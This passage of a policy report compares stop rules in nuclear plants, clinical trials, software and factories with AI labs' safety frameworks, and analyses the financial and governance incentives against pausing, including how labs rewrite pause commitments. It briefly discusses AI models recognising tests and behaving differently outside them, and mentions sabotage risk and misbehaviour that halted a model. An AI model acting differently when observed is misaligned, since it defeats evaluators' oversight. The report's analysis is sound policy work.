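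Statisticians solve this by setting stricter limits for early looks. Under a widely used scheme that O'Brien and Fleming published in 1979, a trial with five equally spaced looks stops at the first one only if the result would arise by chance about 5 times in a million. The limit rises to about 0.8% at the third look and about 4% at the last, which keeps the overall error rate at 5%. The researchers fix the schedule and the limits before they see any data.

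An independent monitoring board reviews a clinical trial's results and recommends whether to stop. Its members see which patients got which treatment, while the sponsor and the doctors usually do not. In the late 1980s, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs that doctors were already giving to heart-attack patients to steady their heartbeat. Most specialists expected the drugs to save lives. In 1989 the organisers halted the part of the trial testing two of the drugs, after 63 of the 755 patients on them had died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. Doctors treating individual patients would have had little chance of noticing the difference.

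The board usually only advises, and the sponsor makes the final decision. A sponsor that ignored a warning would have to explain itself to regulators and ethics committees. The time between reviews has no fixed limit, so a board that meets twice a year can miss a problem for months. Most stopped trials stay stopped, so the rule gives little guidance on restarting.

Stopping a trial early for benefit also tends to exaggerate the benefit. In 2010, Bassler and colleagues compared 91 trials stopped early for benefit with 424 similar trials that ran to the end. The relative risk in the stopped trials was about 0.71 times that in the completed ones. If a drug cut deaths by 20% in the completed trials, it would typically appear to cut them by about 43% in the stopped ones.

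AI developers also repeat safety tests. Suppose a flawed safeguard has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, and staff retest it after each small change. After five independent attempts, the chance of at least one lucky pass is about 23%. A lab can avoid this problem with almost no extra work by deciding beforehand how many attempts count and publishing all of them.

### Error budgets in software

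Engineers who run large online services set a reliability target and treat the permitted failures as a budget. Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) popularised the practice. If a service should work 99.9% of the time, it may fail for about 40 minutes in four weeks. While some of that time is left, developers can release new features as fast as they like. Once they have used it up, they release only urgent repairs and security fixes until the service is back within its target.

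Without the rule, developers who want to release would argue before each launch with on-call engineers who want stability. Instead, the two groups agree on a number in advance, and a monitoring system measures it. In the sample policy that Google published later, disputes about the calculation go to the company's chief technology officer.

A freeze can end without anyone fixing the problem. If a 45-minute outage on 1 June uses up the budget, it drops out of the four-week window on 29 June, whether or not engineers know the cause. Managers can also lower the target or argue that another team was responsible for the outage. The method works only for failures that a company can tolerate, which rules out using it for a model helping to make a pathogen.

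### Cords and the right to stop work

On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who sees a problem pulls a cord, which lights up a signal board and calls the team leader. If the two of them fix the problem before the car reaches the end of the work area, the leader pulls the cord again and the line never stops. Otherwise, that section of the line stops until they fix it. The worker does not have to prove the problem is serious, the leader responds within about a minute, and most pulls cause little disruption.

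According to press reports in the 2000s, workers pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, and about twice a week at a Ford truck plant in Michigan that had a similar cord. These figures are rough, and the plants differed in size and products, but a thousandfold gap is too big to come from the number of defects. Ford's workers formally had the same right to pull the cord but apparently did not expect managers to welcome it.

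Many hazardous workplaces have a similar rule, stop-work authority, under which any employee may halt a job that looks unsafe. NASA had such a rule, and after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia its managers told investigators that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* concluded that this did not reflect reality, and that safety staff frequently accepted critical risks without support from data or analysis.

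How often people use the right to stop work is a better measure than the rule itself. A lab where nobody has ever stopped a job might be very safe, but more likely people there don't feel able to stop one. For OpenAI's Control Room, outsiders would learn more from a published count of stops and false alarms than from another paragraph in the company's framework.

### What a usable stop rule needs

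These four systems, and the failures at NASA, suggest six requirements:

1. Staff on duty can check the trigger within hours. A generator either starts or it doesn't.
2. The person who stops the work does not need permission from whoever owns the schedule.
3. A clock starts when the problem appears, and if nobody has solved it by the end, the work stops.
4. The rule names what stops and what continues, with intermediate steps, because a full stop can be dangerous or wasteful.
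5. The rule includes a condition for restarting, and somebody other than the project's sponsor checks it.
6. Somebody outside the team approves exceptions and keeps a record of them.

The third item counters escalation most directly, because anyone who wants to continue has to do something about the problem first. The table compares the labs' published rules with this list. It includes OpenAI's 30-minute rule for top-priority alerts.

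| Requirement | OpenAI's framework, version 2 | OpenAI's 30-minute rule | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick trigger | Partly: warning scores in biology, mostly judgement elsewhere | Yes: a likely breach of a critical security boundary | No: depends on rivals' models | Partly: early-warning tests |
| Stopper independent of the schedule | No: chief executive or deputy decides | Partly: safety and security teams share the call with research | Partly: RSO decides jointly with the chief executive | Unclear: no decision-maker named |
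| Clock that ends in a stop | No | Yes | No | No |
| Defined scope | Partly: "further development" | Yes: the flagged activity | No | Partly: separates development from deployment |
| Restart condition | Partly: safeguards must meet a Critical standard | None published | None for a delayed run | None specific to a halt |
| Outside approval of exceptions | No: board can reverse a decision afterwards | None published | Partly: board and trust, for major marginal-risk arguments | None named |

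The 30-minute rule does best, and it is the only one of the four written for people on duty. The frameworks mainly cover whether a model should be developed or released at all, which is a slower decision. They don't need a 30-minute deadline, but they could set one that lasts weeks. For instance, OpenAI could promise to stop all work on the model that isn't done under the strictest controls if it has not ruled out Critical abilities within 14 days of the first warning score.

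Labs could also copy the nuclear industry's intermediate steps. Running a model without tools, without internet access or on fewer machines would be like cutting a reactor to 30% power. OpenAI did something like this with Astra in August 2026, but it worked out the steps during the pause. If labs wrote the steps down in advance, engineers would know which jobs to keep running, and executives would find it harder to choose a milder response under pressure.

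### Where the comparison fails

People who run reactors, clinical trials and websites measure hazards they largely understand. Reactor operators have decades of data on how often generators fail, and a death in a trial is unambiguous. No lab has data on how often a model with a given score contributes to a catastrophe, so numerical limits can be precise and still wrong, as xAI's were. A model in training also changes every day, whereas a trial collects evidence about a drug that stays the same.

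Unlike a reactor pump, an AI model can also recognise when it is being tested, so a stop rule based on behaviour in tests is weaker if the model behaves differently outside them.

This objection is strong against rules about capabilities but much weaker against rules about safeguards. The nuclear conditions cover whether the backups work, not how likely a meltdown is. A lab can likewise check whether its monitoring is running, whether a sandbox has a known vulnerability, and whether two people still have to authorise access to a model's weights. A lab could adopt a rule that stopped training within an hour of monitoring going down without a theory of how a catastrophe would happen. OpenAI's Control Room already works this way.

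The penalties differ as well. The NRC can fine a plant or shut it down, and a drug firm that ignored its monitoring board would risk its drug's approval. AI developers wrote most of their own rules and can change them, although regulators have begun to enforce some of the wording. Google and Toyota adopted their stop rules without being forced to, which suggests that a regulator is not always necessary. But those companies stop for minutes or weeks and get better products in return. A lab that halts a large training run gives up far more, and most of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers.

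## How the incentives of AI labs differ from those of ordinary firms

An AI lab that pauses a project loses money and time, as any other company would. A team at OpenAI or Anthropic faces many of the same pressures as teams that build cars or banking software. It has a launch date, executives have shown investors a revenue forecast, and staff pay depends partly on meeting both.

The best public evidence on these pressures is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public, and amended in November. Investors can sue a US company if its prospectus misleads them, so Anthropic had reason to be more careful there than in a blog post. Its lawyers also had reason to list every conceivable risk, so a long list is weak evidence of how worried the company is.

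Anthropic told investors that new models drive customers' usage and therefore its revenue. It called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development", according to Wang and Soni (2026) in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reports that the valuation Anthropic's owners hoped for depended on a forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion in revenue for 2028. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year, so annual revenue would have to almost triple to meet the forecast. A late model makes the forecast harder to meet, as a late aircraft does for Boeing.

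### Harm that a company could not pay for

The law gives ordinary firms a reason to be careful by making them pay for the harm they cause, though this can work slowly. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* recounts that Meta agreed in August to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who raised the issue. Meta could afford to pay, but courts cannot make a firm bear the full cost of its risks if it could cause more harm than it can pay for. Economists call such a firm "judgment-proof".

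CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Anthropic's warning that after a catastrophic AI incident "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover the harm. Insurers normally charge more for dangerous activities and demand precautions before they cover them. If nobody will insure the worst outcomes, a lab doesn't face that outside check.

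Suppose a pause would cost a lab $3 billion and cut the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The expected gain to society is $10 billion (0.001 × $10 trillion), so the pause is well worth its cost. But the lab's owners cannot lose more than the company is worth. If that is $1.75 trillion, their expected gain from pausing is only $1.75 billion, which is less than the pause would cost, so they go ahead. The company's value is roughly what the Associated Press (2026) reported for Anthropic after its first day of trading, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. The other figures are invented.

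| What changes | Gain to society | Gain to the lab's owners | Who is better off with the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10 billion | $1.75 billion | Society only |
| The pause cuts the risk by 0.2 points | $20 billion | $3.5 billion | Both |
| The lab is worth $5 trillion | $10 billion | $5 billion | Both |
| The pause costs $1.5 billion | $10 billion | $1.75 billion | Both |
| The catastrophe would cost $1 trillion | $1 billion | $1 billion | Neither |
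| Rivals bring back 80% of the risk | $2 billion | $1.75 billion | Neither |

The owners benefit from a pause only if it cuts the risk by at least 0.17 percentage points, while society benefits if it cuts the risk by at least 0.03 points. Their interests conflict when the reduction falls between those two figures. The conflict disappears if the catastrophe is small enough for the lab to pay for the damage, and it shrinks as the lab becomes more valuable, because the owners then have more to lose.

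If rivals bring back 80% of the risk that a lab removes by pausing, the gain to the lab's owners depends on whether a catastrophe caused by a rival would ruin them too. If only the lab that caused it is liable, the owners still gain $1.75 billion by avoiding their own liability. If it would ruin every lab, they gain only $350 million. The cost to society also depends on what customers do. If they spend $2 billion of the lost $3 billion on other labs' models, the loss is only about $1 billion, and the pause is still worthwhile for society.

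The calculation assumes that owners care only about their shares. Executives at an AI lab could also die in the catastrophe, and some of them plainly care about that. A lab would have to estimate the 0.1 points too, and nobody has a good way to do that. Wang and Soni quote Anthropic's concession that models' awareness of tests is "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Anthropic added that it may not discover some abilities until after it has deployed a model and a serious incident has occurred. An executive who wants to proceed can therefore choose a low estimate without being obviously wrong.

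### Computing bills that do not depend on sales

By November, Anthropic had $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, with about half due through 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. If that half were spread evenly, Anthropic would owe roughly $108 billion a year. Its revenue would have to rise by about 60% from its third-quarter rate to cover those payments, before any spending on staff.

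Anthropic's contracts include $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft, payable "regardless of actual usage", according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Anthropic also agreed to pay SpaceX, which owns xAI, up to $120.5 billion over terms that extend into 2029. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic expected those payments to reach about $3.1 billion a month by December.

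Anthropic's customers have not made matching commitments. Dagens PS reports that two customers supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025, and that many of its largest customers have no long contract and can stop buying. Airlines have a similar problem, since they lease aircraft for years and sell seats a few months ahead, but they do not usually sign leases worth more than ten times their annual sales.

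Commitments to pay for computing make a pause more frightening, but not always more expensive. A lab pays for its computers whether or not it trains a model on them, so the relevant cost is the value of what the computers would have produced. Suppose a lab pays $3 billion a month for computing, uses 40% of it for training, and pauses training for six weeks. Over those weeks, it pays $1.8 billion for the computing it would have used for training. If it can use half of that computing to serve customers or test safeguards, the waste falls to $900 million. A lab short of computing for its customers loses even less, at least until its models fall behind.

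Anthropic could survive a long pause financially. On 30 June it had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, and it made a small operating profit in the second quarter while OpenAI's losses deepened (Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*). Its share sale then raised about $79 billion before fees, and it planned to raise another $26 billion through a private placement with industrial partners including Google and Nvidia, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic sets its IPO at 83 dollars per share* (2026).

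OpenAI has a similar mismatch. In November 2025, Sam Altman put its computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Google can pay for Gemini out of its advertising profits, so it is the least exposed of the four labs compared here. Google and SpaceX also collect rent from Anthropic. Much of that rent is fixed, so they would keep collecting it while Anthropic paused and their own labs caught up.

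### Shares held by staff

Technology companies have long paid staff partly in shares, but the sums at Anthropic are unusually large. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026) reports 1.07 billion share units that employees had yet to earn by staying at the company, worth about $89 billion at the offer price. That averages almost $17 million for each of roughly 5,300 staff, though senior people surely hold far more than junior ones. Employees also had options to buy another 1.77 billion shares at an average price of $2.91.

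A $3 billion pause would cost a company worth $1.75 trillion about 0.17% of its value, or roughly $29,000 for the average employee above. People earning that much would probably not fight a safety decision over that loss. They would have more reason to if investors took the pause as a sign that the lab was losing its lead. A 10% fall in the share price would cost the same employee about $1.7 million. Dagens PS reports that AI shares fell sharply after Dario Amodei called on 12 September for labs to slow down.

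Staff have already used this influence at OpenAI. Its board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him five days later, after pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees who held valuable equity. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes the episode. Many employees may simply have thought the board was wrong, so their equity may not fully explain the pressure. Still, a board that wants to stop a project has to consider whether the staff will go along with the decision.

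Shares can also encourage caution, because an employee whose stock units take several years to vest loses money if an accident ruins the company next year. This incentive covers only losses in the company's own value, so it does not change the gap in the worked example.

### Founder control and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Shareholders, whose pressure is often used to explain why companies take risks, have unusually little power over Anthropic. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance investors' interests with those of people affected by the company and with its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO*, Anthropic warned investors that this purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities.

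Two groups control most decisions at Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects and removes a majority of the board. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors, and four of them can decide how to use it. Public shareholders get votes but can never outvote the founders, though the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) concludes that they will have "zero voice".

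Each founder keeps a say in the Class F share until they have sold or given away 98% of the stock they owned at the listing, according to Mint. The founders have made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their shares eventually. A founder could therefore keep a vote over the company with very little money left in it. That founder would gain less from a launch and lose less from a disaster that destroyed the company.

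Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has less control over the company than its board seats suggest. It cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, although the directors it elects could. When Anthropic set up the trust, the company's lawyers wrote that a supermajority of stockholders could check the trustees, and that the required majority would grow over time (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). On thezvi's reading of the 2026 filing, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. thezvi also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI*).

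Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL, its members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both have run or advised large organisations, and neither is known for work on AI safety.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can outvote ordinary investors | The founders on most matters; the trust elects most directors | A nonprofit foundation, which appoints the directors | Alphabet's two founders, who have long held a majority of votes | Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX |
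| Public benefit corporation | Yes | Yes, since October 2025 | No | No |
| Main money for AI | Usage fees and share sales | Subscriptions, usage fees and investors | Google's other businesses | SpaceX's other businesses and share sales |

None of the four has to obey outside shareholders, so if one of them refuses to pause, its leaders cannot blame the decision entirely on the stock market. But structures like Anthropic's have a poor record. Fortune (2026) describes a Harvard paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter on the only three for-profit companies that have given guardians of a mission the power to override investors: the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Fried argues that OpenAI's conversion to a public benefit corporation did not solve the underlying problem. Three cases are too few for any firm conclusion, but OpenAI's experience in 2023 shows that guardians can have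 the legal power to override investors without being able to use it.

### The belief that being first matters more

The second company to enter an ordinary market can often do well. Many people at AI labs believe their market is different, because the first lab to build AI that improves itself might gain a lead that nobody could close. According to thezvi, one of Nathan Calvin's complaints about Anthropic is its comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

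*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how a race between several teams to build the first transformative AI could affect safety. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

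A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if any team causes a disaster, where e is the "enmity" between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care which team wins safely. If e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

In this model, if no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level s = μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1. Here e is the enmity between teams, and μ is how much capability matters to winning compared with taking risks. With two teams, full enmity (e = 1) and μ at 1, each team chooses 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams lowers the chance to zero. A larger μ also makes the race safer, because winning then depends more on capability and less on risk-taking.

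In a model of teams racing to build AI, the risk of disaster can rise when each team knows its own capability. Each team then chooses a safety level s = c/(ne − e + 1), where c is its capability, n is the number of teams and e is the enmity between them. A team that knows it is behind therefore cuts its precautions to catch up. With two teams, full enmity (e = 1) and a maximum capability μ of 1, each team's safety level is half its capability, and the chance of disaster is about 67%, compared with 50% when no team knows its capability.

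Critics have objected mainly to the model's assumptions. Katja Grace, in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), argued that people are too quick to see an arms race. A developer that wins with an unsafe system loses along with everyone else, so even a selfish developer can be better off slowing down. In the model, too, a team takes full precautions if it does not much mind a rival winning. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how much each lab would mind a rival winning, which the model takes as given.

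In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued that developers can change their incentives. They are more likely to cooperate if they trust one another, share the benefits, and lose little when another developer cheats. Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talking about a race can be dangerous, since people who expect rivals to cut corners feel entitled to do the same.

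The model also has a single finish line, unlike the commercial market of 2026. According to thezvi, Anthropic's models lost ground to OpenAI's in the third quarter, but its revenue rose 45% in three months, and a new model, Opus 5.5, then put it back in front. The belief that being first matters therefore depends mostly on what happens once AI can do AI research, which nobody has yet seen.

Labs' behaviour in September looked much like the model. Altman and Musk both backed Amodei's proposal to slow down (Varghese, *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*). OpenAI wrote that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Yeni Şafak, *OpenAI details six cases of AI models exhibiting 'misaligned' behavior*). Ten days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in response to the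 success of GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic explained that its proposal concerned future models that could fully automate AI research. That distinction is real, but it allows every current release to go ahead.

### Models that help build the next model

A carmaker that delays a launch by three months can keep designing its next car at full speed, but an AI lab uses its newest model to write code and run experiments, so pausing internal use slows its work on later models. According to Mint, Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

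Growth in code volume overstates the gain in research speed, because experiments still need computing power and somebody has to decide which ones to run. Suppose a new model makes research 50% faster overall. A lab that waits 14 days before using it, as Anthropic now plans to do for work on later models, loses the equivalent of 7 days of research at the old speed. A lab that waits 90 days, the upper end of Amodei's own recommendation, loses 45. A rival that does not wait avoids this loss, and the gap widens if its next model speeds up research even more.

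thezvi reads the prospectus as making self-improvement the core of the business plan, with Anthropic warning that it will lose to competitors if it does not get there. Anthropic also told investors that AI could speed up development beyond the pace of its safety work, and that it had not always noticed a significant acceleration straight away (UA.News). It did not currently expect to be able to let Claude design new frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight. The faster a model makes research, the stronger the case for pausing to check it, and the more the pause costs. Few ordinary products have that property.

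### A mission that can justify either choice

A company's mission can be a reason to stop or to go ahead, and AI labs have an argument for going ahead that most firms lack. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* explains that Anthropic's founders have long believed they have to build the most advanced models to make AI safe. On this view, a lab run by careful people makes AI safer by staying in the lead.

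The argument can justify rejecting almost any pause. Suppose that a lab's leaders think a $10 trillion catastrophe has a 2% chance if they lead and a 3% chance if a rival does. Leading is then worth $100 billion to society (0.01 × $10 trillion). The pause in the first line of the table costs $3 billion and brings society $10 billion, a net gain of $7 billion. By the leaders' estimates, it does more harm than good if it carries more than a 7% chance of losing the lead, because the expected loss then exceeds that gain.

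The leaders may be right, but the result depends on a one-percentage-point difference that nobody can measure, and every lab's leaders are likely to think they are the safer ones. A skeptic at a company that cares only about profit can at least point to the accounts, whereas at a lab with a mission, the people who want to launch and the people who want to pause can both sincerely claim to be protecting humanity.

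Anthropic has said for months that it would welcome a slowdown if others joined. In June, it suggested one on condition that global peers agreed and someone could enforce it, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). thezvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will bring in embedded evaluators on its own but expects the rest of its slowdown proposal to apply industry-wide. The conditional commitments in Anthropic's framework follow the same reasoning.

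### Safety as a reputation

Safety also attracts customers. Amodei has argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand (Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025)), and Anthropic told investors that the market would reward reliable and secure AI. A reputation for caution helps with hiring too. Jan Leike, who led safety work at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic within weeks.

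Public criticism from its own staff can damage an AI lab's reputation. *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (State of AI, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pre-training at Anthropic and another AI company, left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's head of alignment science publicly agreed with him the next day. An ordinary firm would usually try to keep such a senior critic quiet.

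Buyers reward some kinds of safety much more than others. A bank that uses Claude benefits directly if the model follows instructions and reports its work honestly. The bank gains almost nothing from a filter that makes it harder for a stranger to build a pathogen, and the filter occasionally blocks one of the bank's own employees. Reputation should therefore give labs a much stronger incentive to fix the kind of misbehaviour that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra than to build protections like the ones around Claude Opus 4.

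Investors may not value either kind. *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, June 2026) suggested that some would discount the shares because of the company's public benefit status. In its draft, Anthropic called its safety work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear. Anthropic also estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, probably including other labs that train their models on Claude's answers. That is about $2 billion of its $33.2 billion in revenue over nine months, so enforcing its terms perfectly would cost Anthropic most of what the pause in the worked example would cost.

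xAI's owner described the problem in more ordinary terms. In its own prospectus, SpaceX warned that the Grok models' ability to create exploitative images could bring "reputational damage" and a backlash from users or advertisers, according to Gizmodo. SpaceX gave 38 of 277 pages to risks of all kinds, against about 80 of 261 in Anthropic's draft. That is a difference in what the two companies chose to disclose, and it is poor evidence about which would stop a dangerous run.

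How a lab divides its computing power shows its priorities better than its reputation does. Anthropic said in September that safety received 6% of the computing it used for AI research and development in a sample week in July, and 12% of the computing used for AI-driven research and development (The Indian Express). Safety's share of all the company's computing must be lower, because the total includes what it uses to serve customers. One week is a small sample, and a lab has some freedom in deciding what counts as safety. Anthropic's prospectus contains no figure for its spending on safety.

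In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on the control of superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in May 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded the team, that the team had never received that much. A lab under pressure to release its next model can always find another use for computing power promised to safety researchers, and those researchers have no customers who would complain about losing it.

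### Delays that labs accepted anyway

Several labs paused in 2026, so these incentives don't settle every decision. According to thezvi, Amodei replied to Calvin by listing expensive choices Anthropic had made, including aggressive biology filters, the delay of Mythos, a clash with the US defence department, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and the recent gift of about 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. thezvi accepts that these cost Anthropic a lot, but thinks other considerations forced it to make several of them.

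The biology filters and the China policy are the most convincing items on Amodei's list, because customers asked for neither and both turn away people who want to pay. The Mythos delay is harder to judge, since Anthropic was short of computing power at the time. Calvin's list supports the opposite view. It includes about $500 billion in computing deals, a programme to design the company's own chips, and heavy use of Claude in developing its successors. Both lists are accurate, but Amodei's mostly concerns who may use a model and for what, while much of Calvin's concerns how fast the company builds the next one.

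OpenAI held back its largest planned training run in August, and Anthropic postponed its next pre-training run in the month it went public. Anthropic's decision is more surprising, because a company selling shares has a strong incentive to show that nothing will slow it down. Investors paid $83 a share, $5 above the top of Anthropic's initial price range. They may have expected the six-week delay to matter little, and they may also have approved of it.

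The delays of 2026 lasted from days to about two months. For a lab with cash in the bank and computers it can use for something else, a delay that long could cost less than $1.75 billion, the cost at which the invented lab's owners would choose to pause for their own sake. These cases show that labs will accept a moderate cost, but not whether a lab would accept one large enough to hurt its owners.

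Labs delayed releases for longer in earlier years, when they had less to lose. Anthropic had a version of Claude in 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and tested and adjusted it until March 2023, while no competitor had a model as good. Either company would find a seven-month wait much harder now, because rivals are a few weeks behind and the labs have monthly computing bills.

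## How labs rewrite commitments that have become costly

A lab that can't accept a delay it promised can change the promise instead of breaking it. An auditor who then compared the lab's conduct with its policy would find no gap between them, since the policy would no longer require the delay.

A lab that can rewrite its own commitment will keep it only while rewriting it costs more than keeping it. If a pause would cost a lab $3 billion, and dropping the pause rule would cost it $500 million in lost recruits, customers and goodwill (both figures are invented), its leaders have a strong reason to drop the rule. They also have a reason to drop it early, because deleting a rule while the model it would stop is waiting for release looks dishonest. If they delete it a year earlier, they can present the change as an improvement, and may be right. Most rewrites will therefore probably come before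 the decisions they affect, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a lab is evading a rule or correcting it.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

In 2023 Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of models if its ability to build them outran its ability to follow its own safety procedures (quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). According to GovAI, a footnote in the first version of the policy made an exception, letting Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

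Anthropic loosened other parts of the policy before they took effect. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company first planned stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. In October 2024 it decided to require only more testing for models with this ability at the level it had described. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it built models at the level below. Other revisions made the policy stricter, such as the one adding a threshold for AI research.

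Anthropic's large rewrite, version 3.0 of its safety framework, came on 24 February 2026 and removed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross that threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Under the old text, if a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks from misaligned behaviour to an acceptable level.

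The timing looks bad, but Anthropic had already promised a report on sabotage risk for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on the day of that finding. The requirements that were harder to meet applied at higher thresholds, where the old policy implied protecting model weights from the hackers of powerful states. Anthropic cites a study by the research organisation RAND that found the strongest level of such security "currently not possible". The rewrite therefore removed a pause that Anthropic could foresee, rather than one already due.

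### What replaced the pause

Anthropic now lists its own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as those it built for Claude Opus 4 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
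| Help with novel chemical or biological weapons | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on early detection | A strong argument that also covers well-funded groups, probably with security against theft by most states |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Describe its models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring in Risk Reports | A strong argument that models will not carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely |
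| Automated research | Experimental security projects, full logs of AI development, alignment assessments and an externally reviewed Risk Report | A strong argument that covers leading states, malicious insiders and the models themselves |

For known weapons, Anthropic's plans for itself nearly match its recommendations for developers, and it expects to meet those recommendations. The two differ more as the danger grows. At the automated-research threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers show that the risk is contained, but itself plans to work hard on security and monitoring.

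GovAI points out that Anthropic's default has also changed. The company used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did less. It now starts from weaker safeguards and raises them if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead, so the weaker requirement applies unless the company decides otherwise.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is meant to keep up the pressure on staff. It sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and Anthropic grades itself on them. The company says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it cannot reach it. By 2 April it had met two goals by launching its experimental security projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. A company can meet goals like these by starting a project or finishing a document. Another goal, to find more ways around its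 safeguards than its bug bounty participants do, is harder because it involves a comparison with outsiders.

The roadmap can speed up safety work, however, but missing a goal does not delay a model. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could also have promised a minimum staff or budget for the roadmap. Outsiders could check this promise more easily than the quality of a project.

Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause with a commitment to explain in Risk Reports why it proceeded. It must say whether a model's benefits justify its risks, and it must admit when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from competitors' models. If Anthropic relies on that comparison while the industry's overall risk is high, it must also describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. GovAI doubts that admitting unacceptable risk in a report would provoke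 as strong a reaction as breaking a pause commitment would have.

### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Anthropic kept some conditional promises in an appendix on competitors. Two of them concern models past the automated-research threshold.

If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it must delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty also ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, and the delay itself shrinks that lead. For example, if the company were four months ahead and regarded two months as significant (both figures are invented), it could restart after about two months even if its argument wasn't ready.

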